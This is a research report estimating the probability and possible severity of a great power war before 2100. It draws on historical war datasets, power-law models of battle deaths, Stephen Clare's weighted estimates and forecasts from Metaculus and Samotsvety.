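# The probability of war between great powers this century

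## How likely does the historical record make another great power war?

A great power war is one in which at least two of the world's most powerful states fight each other directly. The best-known examples are the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. No such war has broken out since the Korean War ended in 1953, and scholars call the period since 1945 (or since 1953, for those who count Korea) the Long Peace. Some hold that the yearly risk of a great power war fell for good after 1945, while others think the risk has not changed and the world has been lucky. Any estimate of the chance of such a war before 2100 has to take a position on that dispute, and most estimates begin by counting past wars.

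### Counting great power wars

A great power is a state strong enough to project military force far beyond its own region. Lists of today's great powers differ slightly. *Is War Disappearing?*, an online textbook chapter on conflict data, names the United States, China and Russia. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, written for philanthropic donors, lists the United States and China as certain great powers and India and Russia as potential ones. Researchers normally call fighting a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, a threshold from Correlates of War, the standard academic dataset of wars and armed disputes between states since 1816. Proxy wars do not count, so the war in Ukraine is not a great power war as long as the Western governments that have armed Ukraine against Russia since 2022 keep their own troops out of the fighting.

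The Korean War shows how much these definitions matter. American troops fought Chinese troops there, so whether it was a great power war depends on whether China was a great power a year after its communist revolution. The political scientist Jack Levy, who published a catalogue of wars since 1495 that most researchers in this field still use, counted China as one from 1949. Joshua Goldstein reprinted the list in *Data Analysis 3*, which shows the United States, Britain and France fighting China in Korea, with some 955,000 battle deaths among the four. Someone who thinks China became a great power only later can start the Long Peace in 1945. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Dan Reiter (2020) cites a revised dataset he built with two colleagues, which adds Soviet participation in Korea and Chinese participation in Vietnam. By that coding, great powers fought on both sides in Vietnam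 too, and the Long Peace shrinks to about half a century.

The same choices have an even larger effect on the base rate, meaning how often such wars have happened. Levy's catalogue lists 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 that involved at least one great power. Great powers fought each other in 64 of them, about 13 a century, though only nine of the 64 began after 1815. Levy also listed ten "general wars" over those five centuries, which drew in at least two-thirds of the great powers and caused more than 1,000 battle deaths per million population. The familiar figure of about two great power wars a century counts only these general wars, according to a note in *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

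### From a yearly chance to a chance by 2100

Two wars a century works out at 2% a year. To turn a yearly chance p into a chance over n years, take the probability that a single year passes without war, 1 − p, multiply it by itself once for every year, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of a great power war is 2% a year, the simplest estimate of the chance of at least one in 80 years, about as long as the rest of this century, is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. This estimate changes fairly little if the count of past wars is slightly different. Levy reviewed seven studies of general wars, which averaged 1.5 wars a century, and that rate still gives 70%.

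The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. 80,000 Hours concedes that neither assumption is true. The independence assumption matters little, since treating each decade as a single draw with a 20% chance of war barely changes the result. Most of the disagreement is about the assumption of constant risk.

Run backwards, the formula shows how surprising the Long Peace is. If the risk stayed at 2% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without a war was 0.98^77, or 21%. An outcome with a one-in-five chance is mildly unexpected and proves very little. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who used the same 2%, calculated that the world would need about 150 years of unbroken peace before one could reject a constant risk with confidence. (0.98^150 is just under 5%, the usual statistical cut-off.)

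The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that war is in decline, got a very different number from the same catalogue. He put the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one great power war at one in a thousand. When 80,000 Hours asked Braumoeller about the discrepancy in a 2022 interview, he replied that his 2% was the rate of systemic wars, which pull in most of the great powers, and that Pinker was counting a wider class. The estimate does depend on which wars are counted. Levy's list has 63 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945. At that rate, 65 years should bring about nine, and the chance of one or none is close to one in a thousand. But many of the 63 are sixteenth-century wars among Habsburgs, Ottomans and French kings, and only eight began between 1815 and 1945. At the later rate, 65 years should bring four, and the chance of one or none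 rises to about 9%. Great power wars had therefore become less frequent well before nuclear weapons existed, and Pinker's figure is low in large part because it includes the early centuries.

### Has the willingness to fight declined?

General wars are too rare to reveal a trend, so Braumoeller studied a more common event. His 2019 book *Only the Dead*, in part a reply to Pinker, measures how readily states start shooting at each other. For each year he counted reciprocated uses of force, meaning clashes in which both sides fired. An earlier draft counted every use of force, but Pinker objected that some could never grow into a war, such as when an American warship fires missiles at a country that cannot fire back. Braumoeller agreed and changed his measure.

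He then divided the clashes by the number of opportunities to fight. A raw count is misleading because there are far more states now than in 1816, and more states make more pairs that might come to blows. Most pairs are irrelevant, however, since Paraguay is in no position to attack Myanmar. The graded measure that Braumoeller developed with Austin Carson gives every pair a relevance between 0 and 1:

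relevance = Λ(4.801 + 4.50 × contiguity − 1.051 × log(distance) + 2.901 × major power)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A shared border raises the score most. The presence of a major power also raises it, and distance lowers it. For 1816, *Is War Disappearing?* counts 506 possible pairings, with each pair counted once in each direction, and the graded measure reduces these to about 199.

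Braumoeller searched the resulting series for breaks using change-point analysis, a statistical method for finding dates when the process behind the data changed. The software compares the rate of clashes before and after a candidate year. It then shuffles the years into random groups thousands of times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, and keeps the candidate only if the real gap is larger.

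The rate rose and fell rather than declining steadily. It rose in the early 1850s, and the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1816 apart from the world wars. Around 2000, the median rate fell by more than half, which Braumoeller attributed to the end of the Cold War. That returned it to roughly its late nineteenth-century level, still above that of the early nineteenth century. Some versions of the test also show a drop around the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. When he combined wars between states with colonial wars and wars among non-state groups, he found no change in the raw count over two centuries.

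Others have reached similar conclusions. *Is War Disappearing?* repeats the exercise on a newer dataset running to 2014, divided into 20-year blocks, and finds that the rate keeps returning to just under 0.75% a year after the world wars. Reiter expects *Only the Dead* to stand as the definitive empirical test of whether wars between states declined from 1816 to the early 2000s.

Braumoeller's finding may be limited evidence about great powers. States start a war with each other about once every two years, or 50 times a century. Two great power wars are only 4% of that total, so his graph would barely change if such wars stopped altogether. His finding weakens the case that humanity in general has grown less warlike, but it is compatible with a fall in risk among the few states with the largest arsenals.

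Braumoeller attributes the ups and downs to international order, by which he means a security arrangement led by one or more major powers and justified by principles that could in theory apply to everyone. The break in the early 1850s coincides with the collapse of the Concert of Europe, under which the continent's monarchies had cooperated since 1815 to suppress revolution and had largely kept the peace. The break at the end of the Cold War coincides with the disappearance of the Soviet order. States inside an order seldom fight each other, while states in rival orders fight more, so Braumoeller called order "a double-edged sword" in a talk at West Point's Modern War Institute. He acknowledged that he didn't know whether blocs create danger or danger pushes states into blocs, as it did after 1945. If he is right about the pattern, the present situation is not reassuring, because the Western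 order has expanded to reach states that Russia regards as its own sphere, and Taiwan poses a similar problem with China.

### What the dataset leaves out

The most damaging criticism of Braumoeller's trend concerns his dataset, Correlates of War. Before 1920, the dataset counts a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions of a certain rank with both Britain and France. That rule leaves 23 states in 1816, all European except the United States and Turkey. Another dataset, with looser criteria, lists about 135. Critics therefore say that Braumoeller compared nineteenth-century Europe with the twentieth-century world. They also object to starting in 1816, just after two decades of war across Europe and at the beginning of an unusually calm period. A fuller dataset, or one that started a little earlier, might well show a decline.

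Braumoeller granted that the coding was too Eurocentric but doubted that fixing it would support the decline thesis. He said that adding the missing states would add opportunities for war as well as wars. India alone had some 525 princely states, and nobody knows whether including them would raise or lower the rate. He thought it would take a very large correction to raise the early nineteenth-century rate to the Cold War level. That seems a fair reply. His argument about the starting date, that statistical tests exist precisely to avoid being fooled by flukes, is less convincing. Those tests guard against chance clusters within the data, but no test run on a series that begins in 1816 can account for the Napoleonic Wars. Neither complaint applies to the two-per-century base rate, which comes from Levy's catalogue, though that catalogue has its own European bias and includes China only from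 1949.

Michael Spagat, reviewing the book, objected instead that Pinker never claimed a smooth decline over centuries. On Spagat's reading, Pinker describes a jagged and reversible fall, mostly after 1945, and allows for international order as a cause. If so, Pinker and the book's author are closer than their titles suggest, and the remaining questions are whether something changed after 1945 and whether it will last.

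### Why the peace might last

Researchers usually give four reasons to think the risk really fell: nuclear weapons, trade, international institutions and democracy. These reasons do not apply equally to the states that matter most here.

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to think that great power war has become less likely. The United States, China and Russia can all destroy each other's cities, and the political scientist Greg Cashman, surveying the research, reports wide agreement that nuclear weapons vastly reduce the chance of war between two states that both have them. But India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 even though both had nuclear weapons, and nuclear states still get into crises with each other. Nuclear weapons seem to make leaders stop short of war, but that depends on leaders having time and accurate information. 80,000 Hours gives an example from October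 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when an American spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The spy plane's pilot turned back before the fighters met.

Trade may discourage war because war destroys it, so states that trade heavily have more to lose. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that growing trade between the United States and China had cut their chance of conflict by 27%, a useful but modest effect. Trade with China was only 1.2% of American GDP at the time, and world trade was at a record high just before the First World War. Trade gives little protection against war between the United States and Russia, since they never traded much and sanctions have reduced that trade further.

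Institutions look like an even weaker safeguard against war. Countries that belong to the same international organisations fight less, but Russett and Oneal found a smaller effect than for trade or democracy. The UN Security Council is supposed to punish aggression, but it cannot act against the United States, China or Russia because each holds a veto.

The evidence that democracies hardly ever fight each other is strong. It gives some reassurance about relations between the United States and India, but not about US relations with China or Russia, because neither is a democracy. The Soviet Union was not one either, so shared democracy cannot explain why it and the United States avoided direct war during the Cold War.

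Reiter is more hopeful about these causes than Braumoeller was. He ended his 2020 review by noting that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and he found no comparable run since before Napoleon. The run ended about two months after the review appeared, when Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

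### Clare's estimate of 45%

The historical record cannot settle whether great power war became less likely after 1945. In 2022, Stephen Clare, the researcher who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, therefore used two hypotheses to estimate the chance of at least one such war before 2100. Under the constant risk hypothesis, the yearly chance is still 2%. Under the durable peace hypothesis, it fell by 80% after 1945, to 0.4%. Clare gave some weight to each hypothesis, then adjusted the weights based on the length of the Long Peace.

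Clare began with a weight of 65% on constant risk and 35% on durable peace, meant to reflect the arguments on each side before taking the length of the peace into account. The chance of 77 peaceful years is 21% if the annual risk is a constant 2%, and 73% if it is 0.4%, as under durable peace (0.996^77). Multiplying each starting weight by the matching chance gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137 for constant risk and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257 for durable peace. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights become about 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace.

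Looking 77 years ahead, constant risk implies a 79% chance of war and durable peace a 27% chance. Weighting the two gives 0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.27, or about 45%. Clare also tried a more pessimistic and a more optimistic starting point:

| Starting weight on constant risk | Weight after 77 years of peace | Chance of war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 55% |
| 65% | 35% | 45% |
| 40% | 16% | 35% |

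Updating the calculation to 2026 changes the result little. With 81 years of peace so far and 74 years left until 2100, the chance of a great power war by 2100 comes to about 43%. This figure and the others in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations, using Clare's method.

The starting weights are one of two inputs that depend on judgement. Clare tried to imagine how the arguments would look to someone who did not know that 77 peaceful years had followed, but admitted that this is hard because people developed the theories of nuclear and commercial peace partly to explain those years. Anyone who lets the theories raise the starting weight on durable peace, and then updates on the peace itself, risks counting the same evidence twice.

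The answer is at least as sensitive to the other assumption, the 80% cut. If durable peace meant only a 50% cut, the chance of war by 2100 in Clare's original calculation would be about 65%. A 90% cut would make it 35%. The historical data provide no specific basis for 80%. As a rough check from the trade research, if commerce lowers the risk of war between the United States and China by 27%, all other causes together have to remove nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk to reach Clare's figure. Most of that reduction would have to come from nuclear deterrence.

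Clare's base rate also doesn't match the forecast. The 2% comes from Levy's general wars, but the forecast covers any war between great powers, and those have been more common. The calculation also treats every year since 1945 as peaceful, although Clare counts Korea as a great power war. If we instead use the eight great power wars that began between 1815 and 1945, about 6% a year, and count Korea as the only one since, the evidence for durable peace becomes much stronger, and the weight on constant risk drops to 13%. Yet the chance of war by 2100 rises to about 65%, because cutting a 6% annual risk by 80% still leaves more than 1% a year. This estimate deserves no more trust than Clare's, since nineteenth-century Europe had five or six great powers on one continent and may be a poor guide to three or four nuclear states, most of them far apart.

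Founders Pledge used a similar method for a narrower event, a war at least as large as the Second World War. It weighed three models, including the two-per-century baseline and one in which the risk fell after 1945, and estimated about a one-in-three chance of such a war over the next hundred years. Clare's 45% covers any great power war with more than 1,000 battle deaths, including one that ends within weeks.

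## How deadly could such a war be?

Most wars that pass 1,000 battle deaths do not grow much larger. Correlates of War lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and 80,000 Hours gives their median toll as 8,000 battle deaths. The mean is 334,000, about forty times higher, because a few wars were enormous. The Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half of the total. Estimating the danger of a great power war therefore requires knowing both how likely it is to start and how likely it is to grow to an extreme size.

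### The power law of war deaths

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, found in the mid-twentieth century that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war about three times less likely. This pattern is called a power law. Very large events are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a bell curve. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) illustrates this with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

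Clauset refitted Richardson's curve to the 95 wars with modern methods. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, a range that takes in 51 of the wars, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53. The chance of a war with x deaths or more then falls off as

P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^−0.53

If x is ten times higher, the chance drops to 10^−0.53, or 30% of what it was, which is close to Richardson's one-third.

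A curve this shallow has an infinite mean. Wars ten times larger are about a third as common but kill ten times as many people, so they add roughly three times as much to the mean. Each further tenfold step triples the contribution again, so the total grows without limit. In reality the curve has to break at or below the world's population, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Even so, the mean of past wars is a poor guide to future ones. A single war with 100 million battle deaths would quadruple the current mean of 334,000.

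In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller fitted a power law to the same data and calculated the chance that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths would reach much higher tolls. He put it at about 1 in 100 for 10 million deaths, roughly the toll of the First World War; about 1 in 200 for 30 million; and 3 in 10,000 for 8 billion, or everyone alive. Clauset's exponent gives almost the same answer for 8 billion, but moving it by its margin of error, 0.07 in either direction, changes the result to about 1 or 9 in 10,000.

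Braumoeller also measured wars by intensity, which is battle deaths divided by the combined population of the states fighting. He put the chance of reaching the First World War's intensity at about 2%, twice the chance of matching its death toll. The odds differ because small countries can fight very intense wars without killing millions. The most intense war since 1816 was Paraguay's war against its neighbours from 1864 to 1870, which killed 30 soldiers for every 1,000 people in the countries involved. The odds based on severity, the total number of battle deaths, are more relevant to the danger to the world as a whole.

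### Have large wars become rarer or smaller?

Braumoeller's odds assume that wars escalate as readily now as they did in the nineteenth century. He compared the slope of the power law before and after the Second World War and found no significant difference. In the *Journal of Peace Research*, Spagat called this case "weak and confused". Finding no significant difference between two slopes does not show that they are equal, and the two periods could differ in ways the slope does not capture. Spagat also complained that Braumoeller ignored several papers that had found a break around 1950.

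Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, keeping the starting dates of the 95 wars and giving each one a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every six years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 13 years. Yet 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, the peace would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 to be significant evidence that the risk had changed. If there had been no more large wars at all, it would still have taken only a few decades less, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since ruled out that possibility.

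This test could easily miss a real decline. It counts a quiet stretch at any point in 180 years, whereas the durable peace hypothesis is about one particular date. Clauset himself concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

Researchers who search for a break in the distribution of war sizes tend to find one. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) took wars of all kinds, including civil wars, from two datasets. Their algorithm divides the sequence of wars into periods with different distributions of size, adding a break only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty. They ran it with two penalties and put most trust in the breaks that appeared under both. The clearest came around 1910 and 1950, with possible others in the 1830s and around 1994. Since 1910 and 1950 bracket the world wars, the result fits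 a return to normal after forty exceptionally violent years about as well as it fits a new era of peace.

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) studied only the 95 wars between states but modelled wars of every size, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest. They also found 1950 to be the most likely break, but the date is uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. An earlier version of the analysis, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo described in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put the break at 1965.

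Whether wars have become less deadly depends largely on whether one counts deaths or deaths per head. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020), a study of 570 wars, including civil wars, found no convincing decline in their absolute size. After dividing by world population, it found a likely decline from 1947 onwards, with a probability of at least 66%, because wars had not grown along with the population. Clauset distrusts this adjustment because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. World population has risen so fast that dividing by it makes almost any steady series appear to decline.

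The best evidence that wars have become less frequent comes from *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel. It uses Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that includes many colonial wars missing from Correlates of War. At the pre-1950 rate, there would have been about 82 wars in the next 61 years, but there were 49. That is strong evidence of a decline in conventional wars overall, but the evidence is weakest for very large wars, which matter most here. For wars that killed more than roughly 8,000 soldiers, the paper could not reject the hypothesis of no change, partly because there are too few such wars for the test to detect a moderate fall. For wars that killed more than 100,000, the dataset has ten up to 1950 and four since, which is the same yearly rate.

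Changes in medicine complicate all these comparisons. Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine turned many deaths into injuries, making recent wars look smaller than they were. Spagat and colleagues reply that the data also leave out most deaths from disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War and has declined sharply since.

### How wars grow

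In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how some wars become so large. They took yearly battle deaths for wars from 1946 to 2008 and divided each year's figure by the previous year's, so a ratio of 10 means the fighting became ten times deadlier. In civil wars, which supply most of the data, the ratios cluster around 1, and a tenfold or even hundredfold rise is about as likely as a fall of the same size. Very large civil wars tend to become somewhat less deadly the following year, which limits their final toll, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. Simulations based on these ratios, with the level of fighting scaled up, reproduced the spread of interstate war sizes over the past 200 years. Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars.

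The study offers a mechanism for the power law, in which repeated random jumps in the level of fighting produce many small wars and a few gigantic ones. But the evidence for wars between states is thin, consisting of 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, none of them between two nuclear-armed great powers. Fear of nuclear retaliation may well limit escalation in such a war, but these data cannot show whether it does.

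### Clare's estimates of 8% and 1%

Clare's 2022 analysis, the source of the 45% figure, also combined Braumoeller's escalation odds with an estimate of the number of future wars. At the historical rate of one war every two years, there would be 38.5 wars in 77 years. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming about twice as severe as the Second World War, the chance of at least one war that severe is 1 − 0.995^38.5, or 18%.

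That is the result under constant risk. Under durable peace, the same 80% cut as before leaves 7.7 wars. For extinction, Clare doubled Braumoeller's odds to 6 in 10,000, to allow for civilian deaths, and halved them again under durable peace on the assumption that wars would also escalate less. The last column weights the two hypotheses 35 to 65, as before:

| Before 2100 | Constant risk | Durable peace | Clare's weighted estimate |
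|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | 38.5 | 7.7 | – |
| A war twice as severe as the Second World War | 18% | 4% | about 8% |
| An extinction-level war | 2.3% | 0.2% | about 1% |

(The rounded odds used here give closer to 9% than 8% in the second row.)

The calculation treats all wars alike, and Clare conceded that a border clash between China and India is far more likely to escalate massively than one between Belize and Guatemala. If we assume that only great power wars can become this large, the estimates of 8% and 45% imply that a great power war would have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing twice as many soldiers as the Second World War. Of the nine great power wars in Levy's catalogue that began after 1815, only the Second World War killed even half that many. Judging by that record, 8% looks high, unless modern weapons have made escalation much worse.

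### Can the curve stretch to extinction?

An extinction-level war would kill more than 100 times as many people as the Second World War, so the 1% estimate comes from extending a power law far beyond the data. Other curves fit the known wars about as well, and most of them give a lower probability for the most extreme wars.

In December 2023 Vasco Grilo, who thought Clare's figure was far too high, fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years between 1816 and 2014. Grilo measured each year by combatants' deaths as a share of world population and assumed that civilians made up half of all deaths. The power law gave an extinction risk of 0.012% a year, almost the same as Clare's. But the median risk across the 100 best-fitting curves was about 6 × 10^−14 a year, or one in 16 trillion.

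That near-zero result depends on taking the median. The mean of the same 100 estimates is 0.13% a year, ten times Clare's figure, because a few of the curves give very high risks. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the critics who replied, argued for something close to the mean. He reasoned that if only one curve can be right and all are equally credible, the overall probability is the average of the risks they give, even if a few high-risk curves dominate it. Grilo answered that those curves are not credible, because to match even Clare's figure, a curve has to imply that a war which kills a tenth of humanity in a year has about a 15% chance of killing everyone. Clare found this persuasive and allowed that the 1% might be about ten times too high.

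Greenblatt seems right about how to average, and Grilo seems right that the curves should not be weighted equally. But we cannot work out the right weights for wars a hundred times larger than any in the data from how well the curves fit past wars. Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, considered such calculations fun but not science.

Clare also objected that an annual chance of one in 16 trillion is hard to believe in a world with some 12,000 nuclear warheads. Greenblatt similarly argued that Grilo's method would give almost no chance of an asteroid impact that kills a billion people if it were applied to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, yet we know from other evidence that large impacts happen. Grilo replied that the war data come much closer to the catastrophe being estimated, and presented the estimate as a starting point that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

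Modern weapons are the main reason to adjust the estimate upwards. Much of the dataset covers wars fought with cannons and horses. A typical nuclear warhead today is 15 to 20 times as powerful as the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Genghis Khan's conquests killed nearly a tenth of humanity over two decades, whereas a nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours. Biological weapons could spread far beyond any battlefield. Grilo counters that destructive capacity has not kept rising, because the area that a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% from its 1962 peak.

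Counting civilian deaths also raises the odds of a war causing extinction. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, four times its battle deaths. At that ratio, 2 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, and on Clauset's curve a war of that size is about twice as likely as one with 8 billion. Clare's doubling of the odds is therefore reasonable if a future war resembles the Second World War. With one civilian death for every battle death, a more usual ratio, the odds rise by less than half.

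The strongest reason to adjust downwards is how hard it would be to kill everyone. Governments and supply lines would collapse long before everyone was dead, and any surviving leaders would have strong reasons to stop. Many people also live far from any likely target. Even Clare, who produced the 1% estimate, could not see how the Second World War might have gone on to kill every Australian farmer. To leave fewer than 100,000 survivors, a war today would have to kill about 99.999% of humanity. A power law doesn't account for these obstacles, since it treats going from 800 million deaths to 8 billion as no harder than going from 8,000 to 80,000. The forecasting group Samotsvety, which doubted that the power law holds at such extremes, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

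### Clare's later ranges

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare replaced the 1% with a range. Braumoeller's odds imply a 1.5% chance of an extinction-level war over 100 years if wars continue at their historical rate, which Clare judged too high. For a lower figure, Clare estimated the risk from each type of weapon. 80,000 Hours had put the direct risk of nuclear weapons causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's long-term prospects) at about 0.01% over the next 100 years. Clare attributed half of that, 0.005%, to a major conflict, and assumed the same risk for each of conventional war, biological weapons, AI and weapons that do not yet exist. The five add up to 0.025%, but only the nuclear figure is based on a separate estimate.

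Clare's final range for an extinction-level war this century is 0.025% to 1%. The upper end is a judgement, set somewhat below Braumoeller's extrapolation.

The range for a war that seriously damages humanity's long-term future is 0.05% to 2%, twice as high as for an extinction-level war. A war could do such damage without killing everyone, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or if a victorious dictatorship took lasting control of the world. By Richardson's rule, a war that kills 800 million people is about three times as likely as one that kills 8 billion, but the long-term effects of the smaller war are much less certain. Clare guessed that these smaller wars add about as much long-term risk as extinction-level ones, and so doubled the range. The range covers only the direct effects of war, not indirect harm such as a breakdown of cooperation on AI.

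## What probabilities do forecasters and experts give?

Forecasters can weigh current events that statistical models of war almost entirely ignore, such as Chinese policy on Taiwan and the fighting in Ukraine. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of a great power war range from about one in four over the whole century to one in three by 2050, and much of the disagreement comes from how the questions define a war.

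Stephen Clare, whose model gave a 45% chance of such a war by 2100, personally estimated the chance before 2050 at about one in three in the 80,000 Hours profile (30% in a footnote). His estimate is for a conflict that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and has at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. Clare considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions), responded to Clare's 2022 analysis with its own estimates, pooled from five members.

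Many of the other figures come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast. It combines the entries, giving more weight to users who have been accurate before. Users write many of the questions, such as TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) and Alyssa Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021). Two others are *Will there be a China-India war by 2035?* (2021) and *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which 3,300 forecasters have answered. The table also includes estimates from a 2022 tournament, described by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risk of global catastrophes.

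| Event | Window | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power war | before 2050 | 30% | 2023 | Clare's judgement, 80,000 Hours |
| Great power war | this century | 23.5% | about 2022 | Samotsvety Forecasting |
| War at least as bad as the Second World War | this century | 25% | about 2022 | Samotsvety Forecasting |
| Extinction through war | this century | 0.1% | about 2022 | Samotsvety Forecasting |
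| US–China war | before 2035 | 15% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| US–Russia war | before 2050 | 10% | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| China–India war | before 2035 | 12% | August 2025 | Metaculus |
| Third world war | before 2050 | 22% | September 2026 | Metaculus |
| Nuclear catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | by 2100 | 4% | October 2022 | Superforecasters' median, Hadshar |
| Nuclear war that leaves fewer than 5,000 people | by 2100 | 0.074% | October 2022 | Superforecasters' median, Hadshar |

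The Metaculus questions about war between two named countries generally require 1,000 battle deaths. *China-India War by 2035* requires the deaths to occur within one calendar year and excludes deaths in fighting with the other side's allies. To count as a third world war on Metaculus, a conflict must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of world output or over half the world's population.

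### Why Clare's judgement is higher than the model

Clare's model gives a 22% chance of great power war by 2050. It combines two scenarios for the 28 years from 2022. Constant risk, weighted at 35%, implies a 43% chance of war, and durable peace, weighted at 65%, implies an 11% chance. Spreading the 45% risk evenly over the century would give about 20% by 2050. The model's figure is slightly higher because each peaceful year makes durable peace more credible, which puts more of the risk in the early decades.

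Clare goes from 22% to 30% because of the state of the world today. China's economy has been growing faster than America's, so a bargain that both governments accept now may look unfair to Beijing in twenty years. Taiwan is a specific issue they could fight over. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and a highly centralised government. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other on their disputed border as recently as 2020.

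Clare's two figures, a 30% chance of war by 2050 and a 45% chance by 2100, are compatible only if the next few decades are more dangerous than the rest of the century. If the yearly risk stayed the same after 2050, the chance would grow to about 64% by 2100. For it to reach only 45%, the chance of war in the second half of the century would have to be 21%, assuming none had happened by 2050.

Samotsvety is more optimistic than either, putting the chance of a great power war at 23.5% for the whole century. Clare's model gives 27% if the risk definitely fell by 80% after 1945. The group discussed how nuclear weapons have changed the incentives to fight, and possible triggers such as Taiwan, climate change and AI.

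### How the Metaculus forecasts have moved

In June 2023, Metaculus users put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 17%. Their forecast had fallen to 9% by December 2024 and risen again to 15% by November 2025. China was then threatening consequences over American arms sales to Taiwan, which may have contributed to the rise. Because fewer years remained before 2035, the 15% forecast implies a slightly higher yearly risk than the original 17%, about 1.8% compared with 1.6%. The forecast for a US–Russia war fell from 20% in June 2023 to 9% in January 2025 and has hardly changed since, while the forecast for a China–India war fell from 19% to 12%.

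The forecast for a third world war has been much steadier. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) recorded a rise from 20% to 22% in the second month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The forecast was 25% in June 2026 and 22% again in September. Users listed the same key factors on both dates, so these do not explain the fall. Reasons for concern included rising military spending, China's support for Russia's arms industry and the approach of human-level AI, while reasons for optimism included nuclear deterrence and globalisation. As with China, the window has shortened, so the same 22% implies a yearly risk about a fifth higher than in April 2022.

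Two large wars have therefore barely affected the forecast. The war in Ukraine has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, and Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus*, a collection of the site's forecasts, gives only a 22% chance of a ceasefire before 2027. The United States attacked Iran early in 2026, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire before May. Either conflict would become a great power war only if another great power joined in, which forecasters evidently think is unlikely.

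Near-term forecasts about Taiwan are fairly reassuring. In *How Likely Is a War With China?*, Hooper (2026) considers a major war unlikely in the near term but expects tensions to stay high. Improve the News Foundation lists a 10% chance that China will attack or blockade the island during 2026. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 2.5% chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027. Together, these figures suggest that at most about a quarter of such attacks or blockades would quickly draw in American forces. Longer-term forecasts are more worrying. In June 2023, Metaculus users gave a 68% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths by 2050.

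### Why the figures disagree

Forecasts depend heavily on how many deaths a conflict must cause to count. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 49% chance that armed conflict between the United States and China would kill at least 100 people before 2050. Three months later, they gave a 15% chance of a war between the two countries by the same date. Forecasters apparently think deadly clashes are quite likely but expect most to stop short of war.

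A loose definition can also include wars that few people would call great power wars. Matthew Barnett's 2020 Metaculus question *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* covered war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. Two countries counted as at war if they formally declared it, if one occupied territory and there were at least 250 casualties, or if the media described them as at war. In March 2023 the median forecast was 2048. Metaculus later ruled that the criteria had been met on 21 April 2024, probably because Ukraine's wartime budget had become one of the ten largest, so its war with Russia qualified. A newer question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and its 19 forecasters give a median of 2045.

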